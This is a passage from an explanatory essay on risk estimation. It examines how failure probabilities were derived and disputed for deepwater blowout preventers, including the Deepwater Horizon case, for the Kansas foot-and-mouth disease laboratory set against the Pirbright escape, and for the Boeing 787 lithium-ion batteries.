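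Miller would replace the calculation with a reasoned argument about each hazard and its controls. He says this worked for every safety case he wrote and saved money, but his evidence is his own experience. Somebody would also still have to decide how much protection is enough. Stanley would keep the numbers and update them with each platform's own maintenance records. This should reveal ageing equipment, but maintenance records also contain few severe events.

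### The last safeguard on an oil well

Drilling crews fill a well with heavy mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas in the rock. If oil or gas enters the well anyway, the crew has a "kick", and an uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout. The blowout preventer is a stack of valves on top of the well that can seal it. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) describes the Deepwater Horizon rig's preventer, a stack 57 feet tall that sat on the seabed and weighed about 400 tons. Several of its seals could close around the drill pipe. As a last resort, the crew could close the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the pipe and seal the whole well.

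The Norwegian research institute SINTEF collected failure data from the daily reports of 26 rigs that drilled 83 deepwater wells in 1997 and 1998. Its study, *Reliability of Deepwater Subsea BOP, Phase II DW*, found 117 blowout preventer failures and 48 kicks. The study is available from BSEE, the US bureau that enforces offshore safety.

DNV, a Norwegian risk management company, used these data in a study for an oil company that wanted to drill in the Beaufort Sea, north of Canada. It estimated that a preventer with one blind shear ram was 99% reliable. That is the lowest reliability that meets level 2, the minimum that Norway's offshore industry guideline sets for closing this ram.

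Midé Technology Corporation's *Deep Water Drilling Risk Reduction Assessment* (2010), which US regulators commissioned to check DNV's work, shows that DNV used the same method for each component as the NRC staff had used for the relays at Kahl. For example, a preventer failed to close about once in 16,193 days, which gives a failure probability of about 0.04% with a test every 14 days.

A blowout preventer may still seal a well when one of its parts fails, so 117 failures in 83 wells do not by themselves rule out 99% reliability, as the National Academies thought they did. A stronger objection to the 99% figure is that most shear rams cannot cut the thick joints between lengths of drill pipe, which make up 5% to 8% of the pipe's length. If the pipe stops at a random position, a single ram of this kind will fail at least 5% of the time, even if every component works.

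DNV also assumed a 26% chance that a ram would fail to seal after cutting the pipe. Midé could not trace this figure and suggested 33%, because two of the six ram failures in SINTEF's data were leaks through a closed shear ram. But two in six is a share of failures, not of attempts, a confusion Miller also finds in the use of leak tables. Midé found that changing the figure made almost no difference to the overall result, so the 99% hardly depended on whether the ram could seal a well after cutting the pipe, its main purpose in an emergency.

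In 2002 West Engineering, a consultancy working for US regulators, reviewed tests of whether seven blowout preventers could cut pipe. Five had done so in a workshop, but only three of six would have succeeded after allowing for the extra pressure at the depth of the planned wells. The National Academies treat this as a success rate of no better than 50%, although with six cases the 95% confidence range runs from 12% to 88%. The result is more useful as a warning about particular rigs than as an estimate of the overall rate, because a ram that is too weak for a certain pipe will fail every time. A rig's owner can find this out with a test, but West reported in 2004 that only half of the operators accepting a new rig had asked for one.

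### Five failures in 11 blowouts

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, news reports quoted a much worse figure from DNV. According to the National Law Review, DNV examined about 15,000 wells drilled off North America and in the North Sea between 1980 and 2006. It found 11 cases in which crews on deepwater rigs lost control of a well and activated the blowout preventer. The crews regained control in only six of them, a failure rate of 45%.

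DNV's March 2010 Beaufort Sea study contains the same counts and the 99% figure. DNV's source was SINTEF's blowout database. Midé bought access to the database and tried to repeat the count, defining "deepwater" as more than 100 metres, and found ten cases.

| Date | What happened | Midé's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| February 1984 | Shear ram lacked the power to cut the pipe, and an acoustic backup failed | Failed |
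| September 1984 | An explosion had cut the hydraulic lines | Failed |
| January 1985 | Crew eventually closed the well with the preventer | Did not fail |
| May 1988 | Somebody had reportedly removed the preventer | Did not fail |
| November 1989 | Crew diverted the flow | Did not fail |
| January 1996 | Rams closed, but the flow did not change | Failed |
| November 1997 | Preventer closed, but gas was already above it | Failed |
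| February 1999 | Crew did not use the preventer | Did not fail |
| February 2000 | A worker accidentally disconnected the upper part of the preventer | Failed, with a question mark |
| September 2002 | Crew did not use the preventer | Did not fail |

Midé counted the five cases without a failure as successes, but only the January 1985 case describes a preventer closing a well. If we leave out the other four, the preventer failed in five cases out of six. Midé still used DNV's count of five failures in 11, because DNV might have understood the incidents better. Even on that count, the 95% confidence range for the failure rate is 17% to 77%.

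The sample also makes preventers look less reliable than they are, because it includes only blowouts, and a kick that a preventer stops usually doesn't become one. SINTEF's 83 wells had 48 kicks in two years, while the database has about ten deepwater blowouts in 28 years. The 45% is therefore an estimate of how often preventers failed once a well was already out of control, and they fail much less often across all demands.

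DNV itself started from the 45% failure rate and used the component model only to estimate the benefit of a second blind shear ram. It did not treat the model's 99% as the chance of stopping a blowout. In the model, the second ram cut the failure probability from 1% to 0.68%, so DNV reduced the 45% in the same proportion, to about 31%. This is a more careful use of generic data, but it assumes that a second ram helps as much in a blowout as in the model. A second ram would help if a pipe joint blocked the first, but not if an explosion had cut the lines to both.

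Midé thought DNV was too optimistic about backup systems and lowered several figures. For a preventer with one blind shear ram, which a remotely operated vehicle could also activate, its model then predicted one uncontrolled blowout per 3,265 deepwater wells. The real rate was about three times as high, with five failures in 5,611 deepwater wells, or one in 1,122. Midé took confidence from the historical record of five in 15,800 wells, or one in 3,160, but most of those wells were in shallow water, where none of the failures occurred.

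### Deepwater Horizon

Transocean's *Major Accident Hazard Risk Assessment Deepwater Horizon* (2004) was similar in purpose to a safety case. A team from Transocean, the rig's operator, spent five days on it in August 2003, trying to show that the risks were tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. In 2002 the consultancy EQE had studied the blowout preventer's controls and warned that, with only one ram able to cut the pipe and seal the well, it was extremely difficult to remove all single points of failure.

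On 20 April 2010, the crew was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, in about 1,500 metres of water. Oil and gas flowed into the well for more than 50 minutes before anyone noticed. The crew closed a rubber seal in the blowout preventer around the pipe, but it leaked. The month before, they had dragged about 48 pipe joints through the closed seal, and apparently nobody tested it afterwards. Other seals then closed successfully, but gas had already passed the preventer. The gas exploded on the rig and killed 11 people.

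The explosion or fire cut the control cables, so an emergency command to close the shear ram failed. An automatic backup should then have closed it. Either of two control pods on the preventer could trigger the ram, but one had a weak battery and the other had a miswired valve. The rig had no display of battery charge, although the manufacturer offered one.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that the companies had followed an industry standard and tested the device as a whole, although the manufacturer suggested testing its individual systems. A test of the whole device can pass if only one of two redundant parts works, so it can miss a fault in the other.

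The method DNV used assumes that the next test will reveal any fault. In SINTEF's data, both pods lost all their functions about once in 4,009 days, which gives a failure probability of 0.09% with weekly tests. Transocean's witnesses said that a preventer might go ten years without a major overhaul if inspections found no problem. If faults occurred at the same rate but only an overhaul could reveal them, the average failure probability over those ten years would be about 34%.

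The shear ram eventually closed, but the pipe had bent to one side of the preventer, partly beyond the reach of the blades. A crushed piece of pipe kept the blades apart, and oil flowed through the gap. In the tests that West reviewed, the pipe was straight and free to fall away after the cut. No test had reproduced a flowing well or a pipe under compression. According to POGO, an American watchdog group, researchers at Berkeley counted six redundant ways to activate a key component of the preventer. Extra ways to trigger the shear ram could not help if it could not cut the pipe.

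Investigators disagreed about when the ram closed. Transocean argued that the automatic backup had closed it within minutes of the explosion, citing the fact that no fluid escaped two days later when a remotely operated vehicle cut a rod to trigger the ram by another route. BP and DNV thought that cutting the rod had closed the ram, and BP's observers had seen the stack move. The National Academies agreed with them, because a ram that had crushed the pipe on the first night should have reduced the flow, but the fire kept growing. In 2014 the Chemical Safety Board sided with Transocean on the timing. It found that a valve had been miswired so that its two coils opposed each other, and that a dead battery had probably disabled one coil, which let the other work.

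The investigators also disagreed about why the pipe bent. DNV thought that the flow had pushed it up from below. The National Academies doubted that the flow would produce enough force and thought it more plausible that the weight of the pipe above had bent it after the rig lost its grip. The Chemical Safety Board blamed the difference in pressure between the inside and outside of the pipe, which could have bent it much earlier. Transocean said in a statement carried by MarineLink that the preventer "was properly maintained and operated".

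How much the hidden electrical faults contributed to the failure depends on the timing, but in every account the ram closed on a bent pipe and failed to seal the well. If severe blowouts often bend the pipe, many successful tests on straight pipe are little evidence that a ram will work in a severe blowout. The National Academies also concluded that a working shear ram would probably not have prevented the explosion, because the crew had noticed the flow too late. It would still probably have made the oil spill much smaller.

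### Rule changes since 2010

The National Academies found no publicly available design criteria for the reliability of blowout preventers, and no assessment of a whole preventer under blowout conditions. They recommended that preventers be able to cut and seal under all foreseeable conditions, that they be independently certified and continuously monitored, and that drilling stop whenever a critical part lost its backup.

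A 2016 BSEE rule required deepwater preventers to have two shear rams, only one of which had to be able to seal the well, and a way to centre the pipe between the blades. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* traces the changes that followed. The first Trump administration loosened the rule in 2019, after BSEE had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers, and environmental groups sued. The Biden administration tightened parts of it in 2023.

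In February 2026 BSEE proposed to give companies 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a blowout preventer failure. Companies would also no longer have to send failure reports to BSEE if it had chosen another organisation to collect them. BSEE estimates that the changes together would save the industry about $434,000 over ten years without reducing safety (Federal Register, 2026). An extra 30 days probably matters little for one failure. But these reports are also used to estimate future failure rates, so their value depends on whether BSEE and outside researchers can still use the complete data.

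After the spill, the Interior Department separated the bureau that leases the seabed from the one that enforces safety, but it merged them again in July 2026. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats and environmentalists criticized the merger as a reversal of a key reform. In August, the department proposed in the Federal Register to change the requirements for real-time monitoring of blowout preventers in the Arctic.

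## High-containment laboratories: the disputed risk of escape from a Kansas facility

Very few laboratories keep infected cattle, so analysts have little data for estimating how often a virus will escape from one. They have much less than oil companies, which can look up how often a type of valve has failed across their industry.

Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. According to the National Research Council, the United States has been free of it since 1929 and has not allowed research on the live virus on its mainland since 1937. Government scientists worked instead on Plum Island, off Long Island. In January 2009 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose a site in Manhattan, Kansas, for a replacement, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility. About a tenth of the country's cattle live within 200 miles of the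 site. It is also next to a veterinary college that treats visiting animals, which could carry the virus home. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the NBAF Site-Specific Risk Assessment* points out that DHS had overlooked this risk.

After government auditors criticized DHS's analysis, Congress blocked spending on construction until DHS had assessed the risk of an accidental release at this site and the Council had reviewed the assessment. DHS had to assess the risk twice, and its two estimates differed enormously.

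### Filters, drains and showers

In most laboratories, people handle viruses inside a safety cabinet, where a flow of filtered air protects them. Cattle are too large for a cabinet, so the room itself is the first barrier. Fine (HEPA) filters clean the air that leaves the room. Heat or chemicals kill the virus in liquid waste, and incinerators and steam sterilizers treat carcasses and other solids. Workers change their clothes and shower on the way out, and many laboratories also require them to avoid farm animals for several days.

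The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) describes how DHS's second assessment combined these safeguards. Analysts drew an event tree, a branching diagram used in probabilistic risk assessment, for each place the virus might start and each of four escape routes: air, liquid waste, solid waste, and people or objects. Each branch has a failure probability and two reduction factors, which give the share of the virus that gets past the safeguard when it works and when it fails. Analysts could therefore use the tree to estimate both the likelihood and the size of a release.

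Suppose the air in a room holds a million units of virus and passes through two filters, one after the other. Each filter lets through 1 unit in 1,000 when it works and everything when it fails. One unit escapes if both work, 1,000 if one fails, and a million if both fail. As with the fuel tank's alarm and valve, the worst case is much more likely if both filters can fail from a shared cause, such as one technician fitting both badly.

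### From 70% to 0.11%

DHS wrote in July 2010 that the laboratory would bring "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the disease arriving from elsewhere. But the National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) found that DHS's own figures, when combined, implied a nearly 70% chance that escaped virus would infect animals outside the laboratory during its 50-year life, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

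Both descriptions came from the same numbers because DHS had not added up the risk over the laboratory's lifetime. A 70% chance of an escape over 50 years is about 2.4% a year, which can look small on its own. DHS also had not estimated the risk of the disease arriving from elsewhere, so it could not compare that with the risk of an escape.

The Council thought the real risk could be even higher. In its concluding chapter, *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, it noted that DHS had not accounted for the daily washing of animal pens, which releases virus into the air and adds to the load on the filters. The designers had also omitted backup air filters, partly to save money. Congress ordered a new assessment, and DHS delivered it in February 2012.

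| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | About 70% | About 0.11% |
| Average frequency | Once in 42 years | Once in 46,000 years |
| Event measured | Release that causes an infection | Release |
| Main causes | Contaminated objects, and workers without respirators | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The frequency had fallen by a factor of about 1,100. Not every release infects an animal, so the difference would probably be larger if both figures measured the same event.

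The estimated frequency of a release also fell much more steeply for everyday work than for the total. DHS now considered natural disasters about 20 times more likely to cause a release than all the laboratory's operations. This implies that spills, torn gloves, skipped showers, broken filters and all other operational failures would together cause a release about once in a million years. The two main causes in the 2010 assessment were both part of everyday work, and DHS's figures had put releases from them at once in 42 years.

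Some of the fall in the estimated risk may reflect a better design. By 2012 the architects had completed 65% of the plans, which included a zone hardened against tornadoes. The Council's reviewers found the plans sound, but they could not confirm that the risk analysts had used them consistently.

The clearest change in procedure was a rule that everyone working with infected animals would wear an N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters the air. Workers without respirators had accounted for about half of the 2010 risk, and DHS assumed that the masks would fail 2.5% of the time. If we apply that failure rate to the 2010 figures, the chance of an outbreak over 50 years falls from 70% to about 46%. The risk that the masks address falls to about once in 3,300 years, still 14 times the frequency DHS gave for all causes together. The respirator rule therefore explains little of the fall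 in estimated risk, and most of the rest must come from other changes in the model and its inputs.

The 2.5% failure rate that DHS assumed for respirators was also doubtful. DHS cited a study of people putting on respirators in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, but the Council's reviewers pointed out that about 75% of those people had put them on incorrectly. Elsewhere in the review, they described DHS's figure as a tenth of a published rate of 25%, a reduction DHS justified by saying that its masks would fit. A rule that masks must fit does not show that they will stay in place during hard physical work such as handling cattle.

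However, the 2010 estimate may have overstated this part of the risk. It assumed, based on experiments published in 1969 and 1970, that workers can carry the virus out in their noses. In later experiments with a couple of strains at Plum Island and at Pirbright in England, showering and changing clothes was enough to stop workers from infecting other animals. Foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere had considered respirators and decided against them. So the 70% is not a reliable benchmark either, even though it came from DHS's own numbers.

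### Human error and independence

The National Research Council's second review found the 2012 assessment much better in method than the first, but "technically inadequate in critical respects". Its most serious objection was to the assumed rates of human error. In 2010 DHS and the Council had agreed that worker error was the most likely cause of a release. The 2012 analysts used very low error rates that, as far as the Council could tell, came from neither published research nor experience. For at least one pathway, they assumed with little justification that the Kansas staff would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled people in similar laboratories. The reviewers told DHS to look for error rates in comparable laboratories and start from those.

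NASA's managers had made the same argument about rockets that carry people. Better training probably does reduce mistakes, but somebody has to show by how much, and there were no data from the Kansas laboratory because nobody had worked there yet.

DHS also treated all events as independent, an especially poor assumption for safeguards that depend on the same person. Suppose a worker has to change clothes, shower and stay away from farms, and neglects each rule 1 time in 100. If the lapses are independent, all three happen together once in a million exits. But a worker who is late to collect a child may rush both the shower and the change of clothes. If one exit in 10,000 involves somebody who ignores all three rules, the three lapses coincide 100 times as often, although the error rate for each rule has hardly changed.

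Another objection was that DHS's analysts assumed filters, sterilizers and the liquid-waste system either worked perfectly or did not work at all. This left out partial failures, such as a small tear in a filter or a treatment tank running slightly too cool. These faults may also last longer than a complete breakdown, because they might not set off an alarm.

The amount of virus assumed at the start of each tree also mattered. For spills, DHS assumed 36,000 infectious units per millilitre. The Council's reviewers considered 100,000 to 10 million more reasonable, and occasionally 100 million. They said DHS's figure was at least 100 times too low, which fits the upper part of their range, but the bottom of that range is only about three times DHS's figure.

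DHS then averaged its low, middle and high values, giving the middle value 90% of the weight and the other two 5% each. The reviewers called this weighting ad hoc, and it can seriously understate the average of a lopsided quantity. For a lognormal distribution, a common lopsided one, the method gives about half the true average if the high value is ten times the middle one, and about an eighth if it is a hundred times the middle one.

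None of these errors alone would explain a factor of a thousand, but the model multiplies its inputs, so small errors compound as they do in a chemical plant's chain of credits. The National Research Council found that the values DHS described as conservative often looked optimistic, and that DHS had sometimes chosen the lowest value when other data pointed to a higher risk. DHS had not systematically tested how much different inputs would change the result, so the reviewers could not tell how much the errors had affected it.

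Some errors overstated the risk. For earthquakes, the analysts used slow, one-second shaking, although a low building is more vulnerable to faster shaking. The Council's reviewers thought this made the estimated frequency of the hazard about 20 times too high. For tornadoes, the analysts assumed that all the virus would escape once winds reached about 260 miles per hour, without analysing how the building would break. Correcting these errors would have made DHS's total even lower, perhaps close to once in a million years. The total would then have depended almost entirely on the figures for everyday work that the reviewers trusted least.

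DHS responded to the first review mainly by producing a second assessment. In March 2012 it also answered the Council's questions about that assessment in writing and attached the answers, but the reviewers still judged the assessment an insufficient basis for decisions about the laboratory's risk. Congress had not asked the reviewers for their own risk estimate, and they did not give one. They had also examined only a sample of the trees, so their review shows that DHS had not supported the 0.11% figure but does not establish the true risk.

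### Pirbright, 2007

An escape in England in 2007 had involved several of the weaknesses that the Council later criticized. On 3 August, vets confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on a beef farm in Surrey, about 4.5 km from Pirbright. The Institute for Animal Health, a research laboratory, and Merial, a vaccine manufacturer, shared the Pirbright site. They were the only organisations in Britain permitted to handle the live virus. A second farm had infected cattle within days.

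Brian Spratt, the biologist who led the independent inquiry, had very little doubt that the virus came from Pirbright (Spratt, 2007, *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*). The strain was not thought to be circulating in nature, but the institute and Merial had both been using it that July. The institute had used small amounts in experiments, while Merial had grown 12,000 litres. Genetic sequences could not show which of them was the source.

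Inspectors found no fault in the air filters or the systems that kept air flowing into the laboratories. Spratt's main concern was the drains. Merial treated its liquid waste with chemicals, but its site director agreed that live virus probably remained. The waste then ran through pipes to a shared treatment plant, where caustic soda was supposed to kill what was left. The pipes were old and very likely leaked. Spratt thought virus had most likely seeped into the soil and been carried towards the farm by contractors' vehicles, but he stressed that this was unproven and might remain so.

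Pirbright's liquid waste was meant to go through two treatments in series, with a sealed pipe between them. If Spratt's account is right, the first treatment killed most of the virus, and the pipe delivered most of the waste but lost some of it. An all-or-nothing model would not have counted either as a failure. However well the second treatment worked, it could not treat waste that never reached it.

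Government inspectors had recognised that live virus might enter the pipes and therefore treated them as part of the containment. The institute, Merial and the government had discussed replacing the pipes for several years, but nobody had provided the money. The institute's safety officer apparently did not know that Merial's waste was likely to contain live virus. A failure rate for well-maintained pipes would not have applied to these pipes. In 2012 the Council similarly warned DHS that its estimates would hold only if the government kept paying for maintenance and staff.

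In a March 2010 letter, the National Research Council had also told DHS to give more attention to wastewater, contaminated objects and solid waste. The Council's first review includes the letter.

It is hard to estimate a failure rate from Pirbright's record. Its treatment plant was over 50 years old, and one escape in 50 years is 2% a year, close to DHS's 2010 figure for Kansas. But one event in that time is consistent with anything from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 9 a year. Spratt's review also lists earlier releases from Pirbright, which would raise the rate. On the other hand, a site studied because a virus escaped from it will look worse than a typical one, and a new laboratory should have better drains.

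The foot-and-mouth release at Pirbright is hard to reconcile with DHS's 2012 figure for everyday work. If the world's foot-and-mouth laboratories had run for a combined 1,000 years at a rate of one release in a million years, the chance of any release would have been about 0.1%. The Kansas facility could be much safer than those laboratories, but DHS would have needed evidence for an improvement of that size.

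### Incidents that nobody reports

More accident data would help, but the available records are hard to use. US laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must report releases to federal regulators. To calculate a failure rate from these reports, analysts also need to know how many incidents went unreported and how often people entered a laboratory, took off a respirator or handled an infected animal.

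Under-reporting is probably worst for human error. A failed fan can set off an alarm, but a worker who cuts a shower short may be the only person who knows, and has a reason to keep quiet. The records will then understate how reliable equipment is compared with people. If workers report only one lapse in five, an error rate based on the reports is one-fifth of the true rate, and a sequence of three such errors looks 125 times less likely than it is.

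This weakens both DHS's case for low error rates and any attempt by critics to calculate a better rate, since a short list of incidents might only mean that people did not report them. A laboratory that encourages staff to report every minor spill will have a longer list than one that punishes them for reporting, and may well be safer. Spratt found that staff at Pirbright logged minor accidents, apparently without blame, but this did not help with the drains because there was no single accident to log.

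Outbreaks are easier to count than releases because cattle become visibly ill, while a release that infects no animals may leave no trace. Virus could have leaked from Pirbright's pipes many times before 2007 without anyone knowing. Outbreak records therefore cannot provide a direct check on DHS's 2012 figure, which was for releases.

Modellers still have to choose failure probabilities. *Supporting Information* (2024) sets out the inputs for a more recent event-tree model of laboratory accidents and cites DHS's 2012 assessment. The model uses a range of failure probabilities where no typical value is available. If the range spans no more than a factor of ten, the model treats every value in it as equally likely. For wider ranges, it uses a logarithmic scale.

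Giving a range is more open than giving a single unexplained figure, but the choice of scale still affects the average. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 200 if all values are equally likely, and about 1 in 465 if they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Extending the bottom of the range to 1 in a million roughly halves the logarithmic average, so an analyst who is less certain about a safeguard can end up giving it a better rating.

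Congress later funded the Kansas laboratory anyway, and it officially opened in May 2023, three years later than DHS had planned in 2012. The laboratory's safety record will not settle the dispute. If the 2010 estimate was right, there is a 30% chance that the laboratory will complete its 50 years without causing an outbreak. By the rule of three, it would take about 125 years without an outbreak to rule out that estimate, and about 138,000 years without a release to support the 2012 estimate.

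## Boeing 787 batteries: ten million hours claimed, two failures in 52,000

Battery failures on the Boeing 787 contradicted the safety estimates for those batteries within 16 months of the aircraft's first delivery, whereas the Kansas laboratory may never run long enough to test its estimates.

The 787, a long-haul airliner that entered service in 2011, carries two identical lithium-ion batteries. The main battery backs up the electrical systems, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity. Each battery weighs about 28 kg and has eight cells. Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the power system, and Thales hired the Japanese manufacturer GS Yuasa to design and make the batteries.

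### A limit for each kind of failure

Aviation regulators require more harmful failures to be rarer. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) gives the scale Boeing used.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
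| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in a billion |

If all aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours in total, a hazardous failure at the limit will happen about ten times, and a catastrophic one at the limit has about a 10% chance of ever happening.

In 2004 Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787. The existing rules did not cover some of the ways these batteries fail. They are more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself faster and faster, and they contain a flammable liquid. In 2007 the FAA issued nine special conditions for the 787's batteries. The second required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature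 or pressure".

This condition contains no probability, but Boeing's safety assessment derived two limits from it. The assessment classed a battery releasing smoke and fire as catastrophic, with a limit of 1 in a billion, and a battery releasing smoke or gas without fire as hazardous, with a limit of 1 in 10 million. The FAA had reused the conditions it wrote for the Airbus A380's emergency-light batteries, although those batteries differed from the 787's in layout and capacity.

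### Fourteen thousand cells and one nail

Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and added protections to make overcharging extremely unlikely. It accepted that a short circuit inside a cell could make the cell vent (burst a safety disc and release hot gas), but assumed that the other cells would be unaffected. The rate of short circuits therefore had to meet only the limit for hazardous failures. If a short circuit could spread to other cells and start a fire, the limit would be a hundred times stricter, and a rate of 1 in 10 million would be far too high even if it was correct.

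Boeing estimated that rate from surrogate data. According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), GS Yuasa had about 14,000 large industrial cells of similar design in service and knew of no failures among them. From this record, Boeing put the rate of cell venting at about 1 in 10 million flight hours, the limit for a hazardous failure.

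The Japan Transport Safety Board found that GS Yuasa had calculated an upper bound on the failure rate at 60% confidence. For *T* hours without a failure, that bound is 0.92/*T*, so a rate of 1 in 10 million implies about 9 million hours of experience, ignoring an adjustment GS Yuasa made for cell size. For the same hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 3 million at 95% confidence.

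The Japanese investigators thought GS Yuasa should have used a confidence level of 90% or 95% instead of 60%. That is a fair criticism of an upper bound, but the accident formula uses the average failure rate, which is 1/*T* with a flat prior, almost the same as the 60% bound. Raising the confidence level from 60% to 95% increases the estimate by a factor of about three, which is small compared with the error that later emerged.

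The comparison with industrial cells was much weaker. GS Yuasa acknowledged that the industrial cells' chemistry was somewhat different, but argued that a cell's failure rate depended more on its mechanical design and manufacture. The NTSB accepted that the method was normal industry practice for parts that face similar stresses, but found no documented analysis of whether the stresses were similar. Industrial cells do not go through repeated changes of altitude, for example, and they may be charged and discharged in a different pattern. Boeing assumed that its batteries were similar enough to the industrial cells for their failure-free record to apply, whereas NASA had argued that its rockets were too different from other rockets for those rockets' failures to count.

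The evidence that a short circuit would stay in one cell was even weaker. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a charged prototype battery. That cell released smoke, and its neighbours grew warmer but did not vent. GS Yuasa and Boeing said there had been other nail tests, but the NTSB could find no records of them. If we treat the documented test as a single random trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a short circuit spreading to other cells is 95%.

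It was also an easy test. GS Yuasa ran it well below the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70 °C, and without the wire that connects the battery case to the aircraft's electrical ground. After the failures in service, American and Japanese investigators repeated the test under other conditions.

| Nail test | Case grounded? | Temperature | Did other cells fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Not controlled | No |
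| NTSB | Yes | 11 to 14 °C | No |
| NTSB | No | 70 °C | Yes, all of them |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | No | 30 °C | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 30 °C | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 70 °C | Yes |

The Japan Transport Safety Board thought the ground wire mattered because a swollen cell can touch a metal bar inside the case. About 1,000 amps then flow through the case to ground, and the arcs heat the neighbouring cells. The NTSB's first test shows that a grounded battery does not always fail this way, and its second shows that heat can spread the failure without a ground wire. Six tests are too few to separate these effects, but they show that the result of one mild test did not apply to every condition in service.

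The FAA nevertheless accepted Boeing's proposal to leave the nail test out of the certification programme.

### Two failures during development

Two batteries had failed before the 787 carried any passengers. In November 2006, the same month as the nail test, a development battery caught fire while the charger's manufacturer was charging it. Investigators did not establish the cause, but suspected that one cell had short-circuited internally and at least one other had then been overcharged. GS Yuasa and Thales added a switch that could interrupt charging.

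In July 2009 a battery vented during a test of the whole electrical system. Boeing and its suppliers blamed an internal short circuit caused by repeatedly draining the battery too far and then recharging it quickly. They changed the design again to prevent this.

Both times, the engineers fixed the charging problem but kept the broader assumptions. Boeing's safety assessment, dated ten weeks after the second failure, still based its failure rate on the industrial cells. Like EPRI's case for leaving out the relay failure at Kahl, this reasoning overlooks other possible faults.

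Ladkin (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, argues that both failures contradicted the safety assessment and that nobody at Boeing or the FAA noticed. The argument is convincing for the 2006 fire, which probably began with a short circuit and involved more than one cell. But the 2009 failure stayed in one cell, which fitted Boeing's assumption about spreading, and a Boeing representative later cited it as support. The NTSB rejected this evidence because the test was not designed to find out whether a failure could spread.

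### Boston and Takamatsu

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston's Logan airport. A mechanic found flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit. All eight cells had gone into thermal runaway. The aircraft was less than three weeks old and had flown for 169 hours. Only maintenance and cleaning staff were on board, and one firefighter had minor injuries.

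Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed as the aircraft climbed over Japan. The crew noticed an unusual smell and landed at Takamatsu, where everyone left by the emergency slides. Four passengers had minor injuries. The battery was badly damaged, but Japanese investigators found it had not caught fire.

By then, the world's 787s had flown for a little under 52,000 hours. At the claimed rate, the expected number of failures was

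52,000 hours × 1 in 10 million per hour = 0.0052

and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was 1 in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the claim.

That conclusion holds even on a generous reading of the claim, in which the figure of 1 in 10 million applies to each cell separately. A 787 has 16 cells in its two batteries, and under that reading the chance of at least two failures would still have been only about 1 in 300.

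Two failures are too few to give a precise rate. The 95% confidence range runs from about 1 in 215,000 hours to 1 in 7,200, but even the lowest rate is more than 40 times the claimed rate. Stopping the count just after the second failure also inflates the estimate. By January 2014 the fleet had flown 250,000 hours and had three failures, one of them in a redesigned battery. This rate of 1 in 83,000 hours is still 120 times the claimed rate.

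The fire at Boston was even less likely on Boeing's figures. If fires had happened at the limit of one per billion hours, the chance of a fire within 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 19,000.

### Boeing's defence and the investigators' findings

Michael Sinnett, Boeing's chief project engineer for the 787, defended the estimate at a hearing in April 2013. AIN's *Boeing, FAA Describe 787 Battery Certification Process* reports that he cited experience with other types of battery and GS Yuasa's "14,000 cells and millions of operating hours". He said Boeing could not account for every kind of short circuit, especially "unknown unknowns". He added that when a failure happens early in a fleet's life, "it doesn't automatically change our assumptions".

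Sinnett had a point about early failures. One unlucky event should not overturn a well-supported estimate, but this estimate had little support, and there had been two events. Suppose an engineer was 99.9% sure that the true rate was one failure in 10 million hours, and thought the only alternative was one in 100,000. Two failures in 52,000 hours are about 6,000 times more likely at the higher rate. The engineer's confidence in the original figure should fall to about 14%.

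The remark about unknown unknowns is a better argument against the estimate than for it. If analysts cannot list all the causes of a short circuit, they need to allow for the ones they have missed, especially in a new technology. Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, said that the failure rate was higher than predicted and that the possibility of a short circuit spreading "must be reconsidered", according to Air Cargo Next.

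The NTSB concluded that an internal short circuit in one cell started the Boston fire. It blamed Boeing for not designing the battery to withstand the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing. Draft FAA guidance that Boeing had used called for "extra conservatism" when a critical assumption could not be fully justified. Boeing's assessment did not state the assumption that a short circuit would stay in one cell, so reviewers had little chance to challenge it. Boeing and FAA representatives testified that they had believed only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled temperature rise (Werfelman, 2014, *Testing the Limits*).

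The FAA had also never audited GS Yuasa. The agency's Seattle office regarded the battery as a redundant system, so the software that picked suppliers for inspection did not select the company.

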